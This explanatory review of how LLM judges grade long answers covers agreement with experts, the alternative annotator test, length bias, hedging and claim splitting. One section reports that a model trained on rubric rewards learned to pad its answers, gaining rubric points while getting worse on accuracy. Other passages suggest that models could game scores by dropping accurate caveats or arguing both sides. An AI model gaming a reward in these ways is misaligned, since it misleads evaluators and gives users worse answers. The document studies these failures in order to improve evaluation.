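ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. An LLM judge scores each report on four qualities and averages the scores. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had five experts compare reports on 200 computer science questions. The experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time on which of two reports was better or whether the two were tied, and the judge's average score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time.

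In two smaller follow-ups, the experts also rated each quality separately. The first used benchmark questions in or near their fields, and the second used questions they had written about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows how often the judge's scores agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their ratings of the same quality.

| Judge's score | Near own field: overall preference | Near own field: same quality | Own topic: overall preference | Own topic: same quality |
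|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims fully supported by citations | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claim | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The coverage score agreed with the experts more than twice as often when they rated coverage as when they gave an overall preference. Compared with overall preferences alone, the score would look worthless, because an expert can notice that one report covers more and still prefer the other for its better citations. Agreement on the last of the four qualities did not improve in the same way, partly because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. When they checked the same claims, agreement rose to 75%.

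The experts also weighed the qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two people can therefore rate reports the same on every criterion and still choose different ones. This shows up as disagreement in studies that compare judgments of whole answers, but not in studies that compare ratings on single criteria.

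### Which experts, and which answers

The experts' knowledge may also affect the result. The judge agreed with their overall preferences 65.0% of the time on questions near their fields, but 57.3% on their own topics. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a researcher with general knowledge of the field more than a specialist. This would fit the dietitian study, where GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts. But the two figures come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so the gap could easily be chance. The questions and one of the systems also differed between the two sets.

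A further exercise gives the conclusion some support. The experts reviewed cases where they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, with the judge's reasons available to them. They often came to agree with the judge on questions near their fields, but did so less on their own topics, where they more often called the difference subjective.

Agreement also depends on which answers a study includes. Experts find it hard to choose between reports of similar quality, and several of the six systems performed similarly. When Hwang and colleagues kept only three systems of clearly different quality, the experts agreed substantially more with each other and with the judge.

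How a study treats ties matters at least as much. The 55.0% figure counts a tie against a win as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving such cases half credit raises it to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, so they probably used a more generous rule. In *MeditronFO*, a project that trains open medical models, a judge compared pairs of answers to clinician-written cases. Its kappa with the clinicians was 0.58 with ties included and 0.72 without them.

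*MeditronFO* measured agreement only on the 576 pairs for which every clinician gave the same overall verdict. Leaving out disputed answers makes a judge look better, as the results for separate criteria show. All figures are Cohen's kappa.

| Criterion | Judge with unanimous clinicians | Judge with individual clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
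| Safety | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit to the clinical setting | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

*MeditronFO* describes the judge's agreement figure of 0.31 on safety as close to the clinicians' agreement with each other. But the judge's figure excludes the pairs on which clinicians disagreed about safety, and the clinicians' figure includes them. In a fair comparison, the figure is 0.20 for the judge and 0.31 for the clinicians, which puts the judge well behind. The judge does match a clinician on appropriate confidence, which covers whether an answer hedges where the evidence is weak. Counting only the pairs on which clinicians were unanimous would make the judge look much better than a clinician on that measure.

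### The alternative annotator test

A common procedure would make such results easier to compare. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that ends in a yes or a no:

1. At least three people and the LLM judge grade the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researchers set one person aside and use the others as the reference. For each answer, they measure how close the judge's grade is to the others' grades, and how close the set-aside person's grade is.
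3. They calculate the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts towards both shares.
4. They subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because a judge costs less than a person. A significance test then checks whether the judge's share is above what remains.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests.
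6. The winning rate, ω, is the share of people whom the judge beats in this way. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.2 for experts, so the judge gets the most leeway against the most expensive people. The weaker judge in the invented example is right only 65% of the time. Against three experts who are each right 75% of the time, with all errors independent, it would be at least as close as the set-aside expert on 84% of answers, and the expert would be at least as close as the judge on 89%. Since 0.84 is well above 0.89 − 0.20, the judge would usually pass with 100 answers. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, but not necessarily as accurate as the experts.

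The test can still be stricter than a plain comparison. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 68% of items, while pairs of people agreed on 66%. By the reasoning that Zheng and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4o was as good as a person, but its winning rate on the test was 0. That result doesn't prove GPT-4o was worse, because a judge also fails when the data are too few or too noisy to settle the question. Most MT-Bench items had only about two human graders, so the test usually compared GPT-4o and a human grader against just one other person.

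In the same study, two measures of agreement with people ranked GPT-4o and the small model Mistral 7B in opposite order. On SummEval, where people rate summaries from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.54 and Mistral's at 0.12. Yet Mistral was at least as close to the other raters as a person left out of the group 62% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On one of the four qualities, consistency with the source text, people gave the top score 89% of the time. The other LLMs gave it about 30% of the time, while Mistral gave it most of the time and so matched the usual score without being able to tell good summaries from bad ones.

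The LLMs' success also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, they passed when judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately.

Tests of whether a judge agrees with human graders normally require every person to grade the same answers, which rules out many datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test draws three human grades for each answer, replaces one with the judge's grade, and measures how much agreement among the three falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. The study covered 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each. The dataset affected the results most. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and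 none passed on persuasiveness.

Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset, of small photographs of objects, because it came with correct labels. Of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks with a right answer, but a pass means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement, so the researchers advise against using the test below 0.2.

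Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors remain a problem for every test that relies on human grades. In their simulation of a shared bias, worse judges still passed less than 5% of the time. But the invented judge with ten extra shared errors agrees with the experts exactly as often as the experts agree with each other. Replacing an expert with it would leave the panel's agreement unchanged, so it would pass given enough answers.

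### A German law judge that passes on half the test

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test of Calderon and colleagues to long legal answers. The study used 45 solutions to 15 exam-style cases in German law. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and LLMs wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The author of each case also graded its solutions. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and a reference solution.

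On the 30 solutions by people, the judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. That near-perfect figure comes from errors that cancelled out, since the judge was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' mean on any one solution. (The reviewers themselves were far apart, with an average of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest grade for a solution.)

| | Human-written, with or without AI help (30) | Model-written (15) |
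|---|---|---|
| Judge's average minus reviewers' average | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Typical distance from reviewers' mean | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Correlation with reviewers' mean | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Winning rate, other reviewers as reference | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Winning rate, case author as reference | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last row uses a version of the test for a single trusted expert. The case author's grade is the only reference, and the winning rate is the share of the five reviewers whose grades are no closer to it than the judge's. The judge passes the test on the human-written solutions and fails it on the model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues set ε at 0.20 here instead of 0.15 and call this stricter, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass, and the judge still failed on the model-written solutions.

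Both verdicts rest on very little data. The winning rate of 0.60 means that the judge beat three of five reviewers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions. In one comparison, the judge was closer than the reviewer to the other reviewers on six of nine solutions, but that wasn't enough for a win. The small sample may therefore explain some of the failure.

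It probably isn't the whole explanation. The correlation and kappa also fell, though they come from the same few solutions, and none of the five other LLM judges passed on the model-written solutions either. These solutions weren't harder for people to grade, since reviewers were about as consistent with each other on them (0.69, where 1 is perfect) as on the unaided human ones (0.71). The weakness matters because BenGER is meant to compare LLMs, so the judge mainly has to grade model-written solutions.

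### Single answers, averages and published scores

A judge that is unreliable on single answers can still rank systems fairly well, because averaging many grades reduces random error. In ScholarQA-CS2, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for the averages of the six systems. Hwang and colleagues then left out one system, Elicit, which the experts tended to rank lower than the judge did, perhaps because the study had reformatted its reports. The correlation for averages rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the comparisons where the experts agreed. With so few systems, two papers could report very different levels of agreement from the same data, depending on whether they included a single system.

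The six judges in BenGER ranked 12 LLMs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the main judge and each of the others, but the share of solutions they passed ranged from 58% to 88%. Their leniency also depended on who had written the solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 6.8 points higher than the reviewers on human-written solutions and 18.2 points higher on model-written ones, so it would give LLMs an undeserved advantage of about 11 points over people. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The similar rankings show that the judges agree with each other, but not that they agree with the reviewers, who hadn't graded enough model-written solutions to produce their own ranking.

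*MeditronFO*'s comparison of HealthBench graders shows a similar problem. The table lists the scores each grader gave the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. "Hard" is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and the last column covers only the 34 general criteria.

| Grader | All conversations | Hard | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
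| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's leniency on the criteria for individual conversations outweighs its strictness on the general ones, so it gives a higher overall score than GPT-4.1 does. OpenAI graded a different set of answers from the model, so a little of the difference could come from the answers. But Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, and their scores still differed by 9.4 points on the full benchmark and 15.8 on the hard subset.

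No single correction can make these scores comparable. Subtracting 6.9 points from Gemma's score would make it match OpenAI's on the full benchmark, but it would leave the score on the hard subset 4.7 points too high and widen the gap on the general criteria to 13.3 points. The right correction for another model would depend on which kinds of criteria it tends to meet.

A test of agreement with physicians would not have revealed the difference, because GPT-4.1 and Gemma have almost the same macro F1 on the general criteria. As with the fire-safety judge, that measure doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

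## How answer length affects the score

Suppose doubling the length of the aspirin reply raises its score. If the new text only repeats the old, the judge is rewarding length itself. If it adds ten more facts about aspirin, some may happen to match criteria of the form "mentions X", whether or not the person needed them. If it explains which signs of bleeding to watch for, the reply may be better. A correlation between length and score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have had to separate them by experiment.

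### Whether judges like length for its own sake

Early LLM judges tended to score longer answers higher, a tendency known as verbosity bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, and sometimes even when the longer answer was wrong.

Newer judges still often pick the longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary can cover more of the article, so the 74% may partly reflect quality.

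*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested separately whether judges favour longer answers for their length or for their completeness. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one with no new facts. In other pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer one was more complete. Three of the five judges tended to favour the padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude leaned slightly against them at −0.12. These four judges also chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so even the three that favoured padding could detect missing content.

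Other tests find almost no bias. Norman and colleagues measured it at 0.010 or less for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, though they warn against assuming the same for other tasks or rubrics. Some automated graders are biased toward shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during an LLM's training, on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Four of them did better when the right solution was concise. The fifth, based on an older and smaller kind of language model called DeBERTa, picked the right solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise.

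*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared LLM judges' choices with people's. Its dataset records which answer people preferred in 1.3 million pairs of long answers, mostly based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a sample of roughly 1,400 pairs, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419. It chose the longer answer in 248 of these and the shorter in 171, so it picked the longer answer 77 more times than people did, a difference of five or six percentage points. The difference was 64 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33 for Llama 4 Scout. Verbosity bias explains only a small part of the disagreement, since without those 77 extra choices GPT-4o would still have differed from people on 342 pairs.

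Jahan and colleagues also trained a much simpler grader, a logistic regression. It takes nine scores for each answer, including completeness, coherence and conciseness, and uses a weighted sum of the differences to predict which answer people chose. It matched people's choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. A one-point gap could easily be due to chance in a sample this size.

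The simple model has the advantage that anyone can inspect its weights. But the claim that verbosity bias doesn't affect it is doubtful, because LLMs supply several of its nine scores. These include coherence and completeness, which have the largest positive weights, so an LLM's preference for longer answers could raise those scores and therefore the overall score. The result is also weak evidence about specialist advice, because most of the voters were not grading as experts and the dataset excludes requests for personal advice, such as the aspirin question.

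### How a rubric can reward extra statements

A judge with no preference for length can still give longer answers higher scores if the rubric mostly rewards additions. Presence criteria give credit for containing something, such as "Names serious bleeding as a harm", while absence criteria give credit for avoiding something, such as a false claim about dosage. Each extra statement can meet a presence criterion but can also fail an absence criterion. If the rubric has few absence criteria, extra statements are unlikely to lower the score much.

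Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical questions, using an LLM judge's scores on such rubrics as the reward. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across versions of the model answering the same question, answer length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting presence criteria and about 0 with meeting absence criteria.

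Three stronger LLMs then compared the answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. On 304 of the 432 questions where both comparisons had a clear winner, they picked the trained model's answer when they had the rubric and the original model's answer when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
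|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Factual correctness ratings fell partly because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If one claim in 20 is false, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and an answer with 60 has three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating even though its error rate is the same. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, so a patient would read more false statements, but false claims were not a larger share of the total.

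The overall rating is not a neutral standard either, because the LLMs were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They still found the trained model's answers more complete, so the rubric scores reflected some real improvement as well as padding.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between presence criteria and length is a correlation. Training changed many things about the answers at once, so showing that the criteria caused the growth would require retraining with different weights or more absence criteria. The same model's answers to HealthBench questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and lost only 0.42 points on factual correctness. The paper connects these weaker effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so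 their balance can't explain why its answers were shorter.

Rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it shortened a model's answers to health questions from an average of 683 tokens (words or parts of words) to 425 with rubrics written by people, and to 364 with the project's own criteria.

### When the longer answer is better

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives evidence that longer answers can score higher because they are more complete. Six LLM judges used rubrics to grade six sets of answers, three from each of two models. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, which looks like strong verbosity bias. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's (about 520 characters against 230), yet their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Among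 the three shorter sets, scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 although length hardly varied.

The paper concludes that the judges were rewarding answers for the criteria they covered, and that answers to the same question tended to be longer when they covered more criteria. This is plausible, but the comparison between the two models is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If the model with longer answers also wrote worse ones, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference in quality. All the answers were also much shorter than a typical reply on HealthBench.

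Asking the same model for longer answers removes the difference between writers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* had two models give concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from 820 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose too. However, a model asked for detail adds medical content as well as words, so the increase in scores includes the effect of better answers along with any reward for length.

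### OpenAI's deduction for length

OpenAI corrects for length on HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of how well models help clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the rule, which makes no adjustment at 2,000 characters and deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above that:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

If a model scores 60 with 4,000-character answers, its answers are 2,000 characters over the 2,000-character baseline, or four steps of 500. It loses 4 × 1.47 = 5.88 points, which leaves 54.1. Answers under the baseline gain points at the same rate, so a score of 60 with 1,000-character answers becomes 62.9.

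The rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on its hard subset, but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses just the general criteria. Models already score about 95 there, so extra text can add little.

The correction can change which model comes first. These are the HealthBench results that OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
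|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these models, is third on raw scores and first after the adjustment. Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on how the deduction rate was estimated. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the scores. The wordier settings probably added useful content as well as padding, so the deduction also removes some credit for completeness. An adjusted score is therefore best read as an estimate of how a model would score with answers of about 2,000 characters. The estimate may be less accurate for other companies' models, whose scores could rise with length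 at a different rate.

### Whether a flat deduction is fair to qualified answers

The length deduction hurts most when a qualification earns no points under the rubric. The aspirin reply has a sentence of about 150 characters explaining that the balance may differ for people with a high risk of heart disease and a low risk of bleeding. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, that sentence would lower the score by 0.4 points. The sentence about serious bleeding leads to a similar deduction but meets a criterion worth 3 of the invented rubric's 10 points, or 30 on a scale of 100. The qualification meets none of the three criteria, so it can only lower the score, even though it reflects the American College of Cardiology's position.

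One such sentence barely changes the score, but ten would lower it by about 4.3 points. That is slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional after the adjustment. A developer could get the same increase by training a model to leave out accurate exceptions that the rubric's writers hadn't thought of.

The flat rate also gives no credit for matching length to difficulty. A model that writes 1,000 characters on a simple question and 4,000 on a contested one loses as much as a model that writes 2,500 on both. The rule doesn't single out any model, since they all answer the same questions, but it leaves this difference unrewarded. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* partly addresses the problem by using a different reference length for each level of its tasks. Experts could address it more precisely by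 writing criteria that deduct points for irrelevant or repeated material. Such criteria would penalise padding but not necessary qualifications. However, they would take more of the experts' time, and a judge would again have to tell the two apart.

### A correction that changed almost nothing

Differences in answer length don't always distort a comparison. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers research questions about running LLMs efficiently. The researchers had LLM judges compare it with rival systems, then used a statistical model to estimate what each system would have scored with answers of 1,240 words. Adjusting for length moved scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed no ranking.

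This is good evidence that verbosity bias didn't decide that comparison, but the result may not carry over to medicine or law. All the systems used the same LLM, GPT-5.5, and the same output limit, so their answers may have been similar in length, which would leave little verbosity bias to correct. For some tasks, the correct answer was also that the evidence didn't support a general recommendation, and extra material could hardly improve that answer.

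A large length adjustment can also leave a ranking unchanged. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowered the scores of the five OpenAI models by 3.5 to 5.4 points, but their order stayed the same because their raw scores were further apart than on HealthBench. OpenAI publishes the raw score and average length next to each adjusted score, so readers can check this.

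## How hedging and indirect wording affect the score

Adding the word "probably" can decide whether a judge accepts an answer, though the word is too short for a length adjustment to matter. Softer wording can also leave a grader unsure whether a reply gives an answer at all, and software can drop it when splitting a reply into separate claims.

### Adding doubt to a correct answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of how judges react to hedges. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, half by GPT-4 and half by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then added a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or of certainty, such as "I am confident", without changing the answer. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer being graded, which it marked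 as correct or incorrect.

The table covers GPT-4's 1,000 answers, of which 84.4% were correct. The last two columns give the score GPT-4 would have received, based on the judges' published error rates.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct answers accepted: hedged | GPT-4's score: plain | GPT-4's score: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 88.5% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 85.0% | 81.2% |
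| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 64.0% |

With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as the judge, hedging would cut the score by more than half. According to the paper, larger judges handle hedging better, but GPT-4o did much worse than Llama-3-70B, so size can't fully explain the difference. GPT-4 Turbo's small gain is doubtful. On questions from one of the two source datasets, adding hedges lowered its acceptance rate for correct answers by 3.6 percentage points. That drop means at least 14 newly rejected answers, but the overall figures allow for only about five.

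Hedges also made most judges reject more of the wrong answers. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly and 87.2% when they were hedged. Hedging had made it more likely to reject answers whether they were right or wrong, so a test that used only wrong answers would have made it look like a better judge.

Hedging hardly affected how accurately people graded. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers in one of the versions, and their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Graders agreed with each other somewhat less on the hedged answers (a kappa of 0.68 against 0.79), but different people graded each version, so the hedges may not be the reason.

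The size of the judges' drop depends partly on the choice of hedges. EMBER used the 20 most common phrases of doubt in LLM output, in proportion to their frequency. "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" made up 21% of the hedges used. A reply that attaches "seems unlikely" to the right answer comes close to denying it, so a strict judge could defend rejecting it. The aspirin reply's "probably" and "may" are milder, and EMBER doesn't report the effect of such mild hedges separately.

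Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the problem. When only the correct answer in a pair was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. In another test, Llama-3-70B compared answers by GPT-4o with answers by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It chose GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when they were hedged. The same judge lost just three points on single answers. The effect was probably larger in pairs because both answers could be right, so the judge chose between them based on the hedge.

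Warning the judges that such phrases might mislead them and asking them to reason step by step both reduced the bias, but neither removed it. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. A benchmark designer can easily repeat the test by adding hedges to a few hundred answers with known grades and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

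### What a hedge reveals about the answer

EMBER's hedges were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, so they should not have affected the scores given by a judge with a reference answer. LLMs' own hedges do give some indication of correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 short factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. When the models attempted an answer, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

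The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a judge that can't check the facts would have some reason to trust a hedged answer less. Rejecting every hedged answer would still be a poor rule, because it would miss about three quarters of the wrong answers and throw out some right ones. The models' wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that has a reliable reference answer gains nothing from the hedge, because it can check the answer itself.

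A grader could instead score whether the doubt was justified. One standard penalty, the Brier score, does this for stated probabilities:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 99% confidence has a penalty of almost 0 if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. Hedging therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer but increases it for a right one.

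Confidence expressed in words is harder to score than confidence given as a number, because readers interpret the words differently. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the same correct answer gets a penalty of 0.16 from the first and 0.02 from the second. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent an answer's confidence as a spread of possible readings. Their penalty is largest when readers agree that a wrong answer sounded confident. In one test, the average penalty for such answers was 2.93. It was 0.49 for wrong answers that also sounded fairly confident but that readers interpreted in widely different ways.

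The "readers" in that study were three small LLMs, and a fourth LLM decided which answers were correct. If the fourth model had a bias like the one EMBER found, it would mark some hedged answers wrong because of their hedges, which would make the doubt in those answers look justified. The method also needs a known right answer. Whether one 62-year-old had a heart attack doesn't show whether "probably not worthwhile" was right about aspirin.

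For contested questions, it may be more practical for experts to write criteria that state where a reply should express uncertainty. Physicians seem able to apply such criteria fairly consistently, since they disagreed least about the hedging criteria in HealthBench.

### Grading an answer that argues both sides

Some replies don't lean either way. Suppose a model answers the aspirin question by describing only the positions of the US Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Cardiology. If the answer key is "no", the grade depends on how the grader's instructions treat such replies.

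A grader told to give credit if any part is right would accept the reply, because it includes the case against aspirin. The grader would also have accepted the reply if the key had been "yes", so a model could pass every question of this kind by arguing both sides. A grader told to ignore tone and grade the conclusion can correctly count "probably not worthwhile" as "no", but it has nothing to compare with the key when a reply has no conclusion. The grader could instead mark the reply "not attempted", which is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether such replies lower the model's score.

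These choices can affect the score more than the model's knowledge does. Suppose a model replies to 100 questions. It gives 60 firm answers, 54 of them right, and 20 hedged answers, 14 of them right. In the other 20 replies, it argues both sides without reaching a conclusion.

| Instruction to the grader | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept a reply if any part of it is right | 88% |
| Ignore tone, and count a missing conclusion as wrong | 68% |
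| Leave out replies without a conclusion as "not attempted" | 85% |
| Leave out hedged replies as well | 90% |
| Count hedged and two-sided replies as wrong | 54% |

The second and third rules seem the most defensible, because both give a hedged conclusion the same credit as a firm one. Their scores differ by 17 points only because of the two-sided replies, so a benchmark that leaves those out should also report how many there were. Otherwise a model could raise its score by giving two-sided replies to hard questions.

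Published graders handle hedging in different ways. EMBER's prompt allowed only "yes" or "no". Sadi and colleagues used a third label for replies that decline to answer or only ask for clarification. They graded the content of any reply that committed to one or more possible answers. The paper's wording of that rule leaves open whether a reply with one right answer out of two counts as correct.

The researchers' own raters didn't follow the rubric at first. They marked most replies that only asked for the missing detail, such as which team the user meant, as wrong. The two raters agreed closely (a kappa of 0.85) because they made the same mistake. Both had graded 19 of these replies, and both marked all 19 wrong. The researchers noticed this when they compared the labels with the rubric, and moved 247 replies to the third label. Without that correction, the error rate on questions with a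 missing detail could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used pattern matching to find replies in which a model refused or said it didn't know, and left them out of most scores. In a task about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, they counted refusals as correct. Pattern matching is consistent and takes little compute, but it can confuse a real "I don't know" with a reply like those in EMBER, which begin with doubt and then give the answer.

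Their study also shows that a warm tone can make it unclear what a reply is claiming. One model trained to sound warmer told a user that his wife's symptoms "could point to" bipolar disorder, then added that only a doctor could say for certain. A grader that ignores tone would score this as a diagnosis, while one that looks for disclaimers might score it as no answer, even though the husband would probably hear a diagnosis. (The same problem arises in safety benchmarks when a model attaches a warning to dangerous instructions.) The choice of grader matters because the warmer models' error rate on questions with clear answers was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and a grader that didn't count softly worded errors would have missed part of that increase.

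### Conditions lost when software splits an answer into claims

Many automated graders have an LLM split a long answer into short claims, check each claim against a source, and report the share that the source supports. This makes errors easier to find, but splitting the answer can remove a hedge or condition. The aspirin reply says that some specialists would consider a low dose if the risk of heart disease is high and the risk of bleeding is low. If the splitter keeps only "Some specialists would consider a low dose", the checker may approve a far broader claim than the one in the reply.

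*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of splitting answers into claims, using 300 medical answers that an LLM had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit. FActScore, the best known, was designed for biographies. VeriScore keeps only claims that a checker could verify, and MedScore, the paper's own method, includes instructions to keep conditions attached to claims. One answer said that doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore split this into three claims, including "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first states as fact something that the answer only supposed, and the second leaves out the condition.

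The table shows the share of claims that two LLMs judged true from their own knowledge. Two people also counted how many claims from three of the answers had lost a condition or other qualification.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Claims that lost a condition | Score with GPT-4o | Score with OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 17 of 75 | 32.0% | 84.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 4 of 39 | 70.5% | 95.1% |
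| VeriScore | 3.9 | 0 of 10 | 81.9% | 94.3% |

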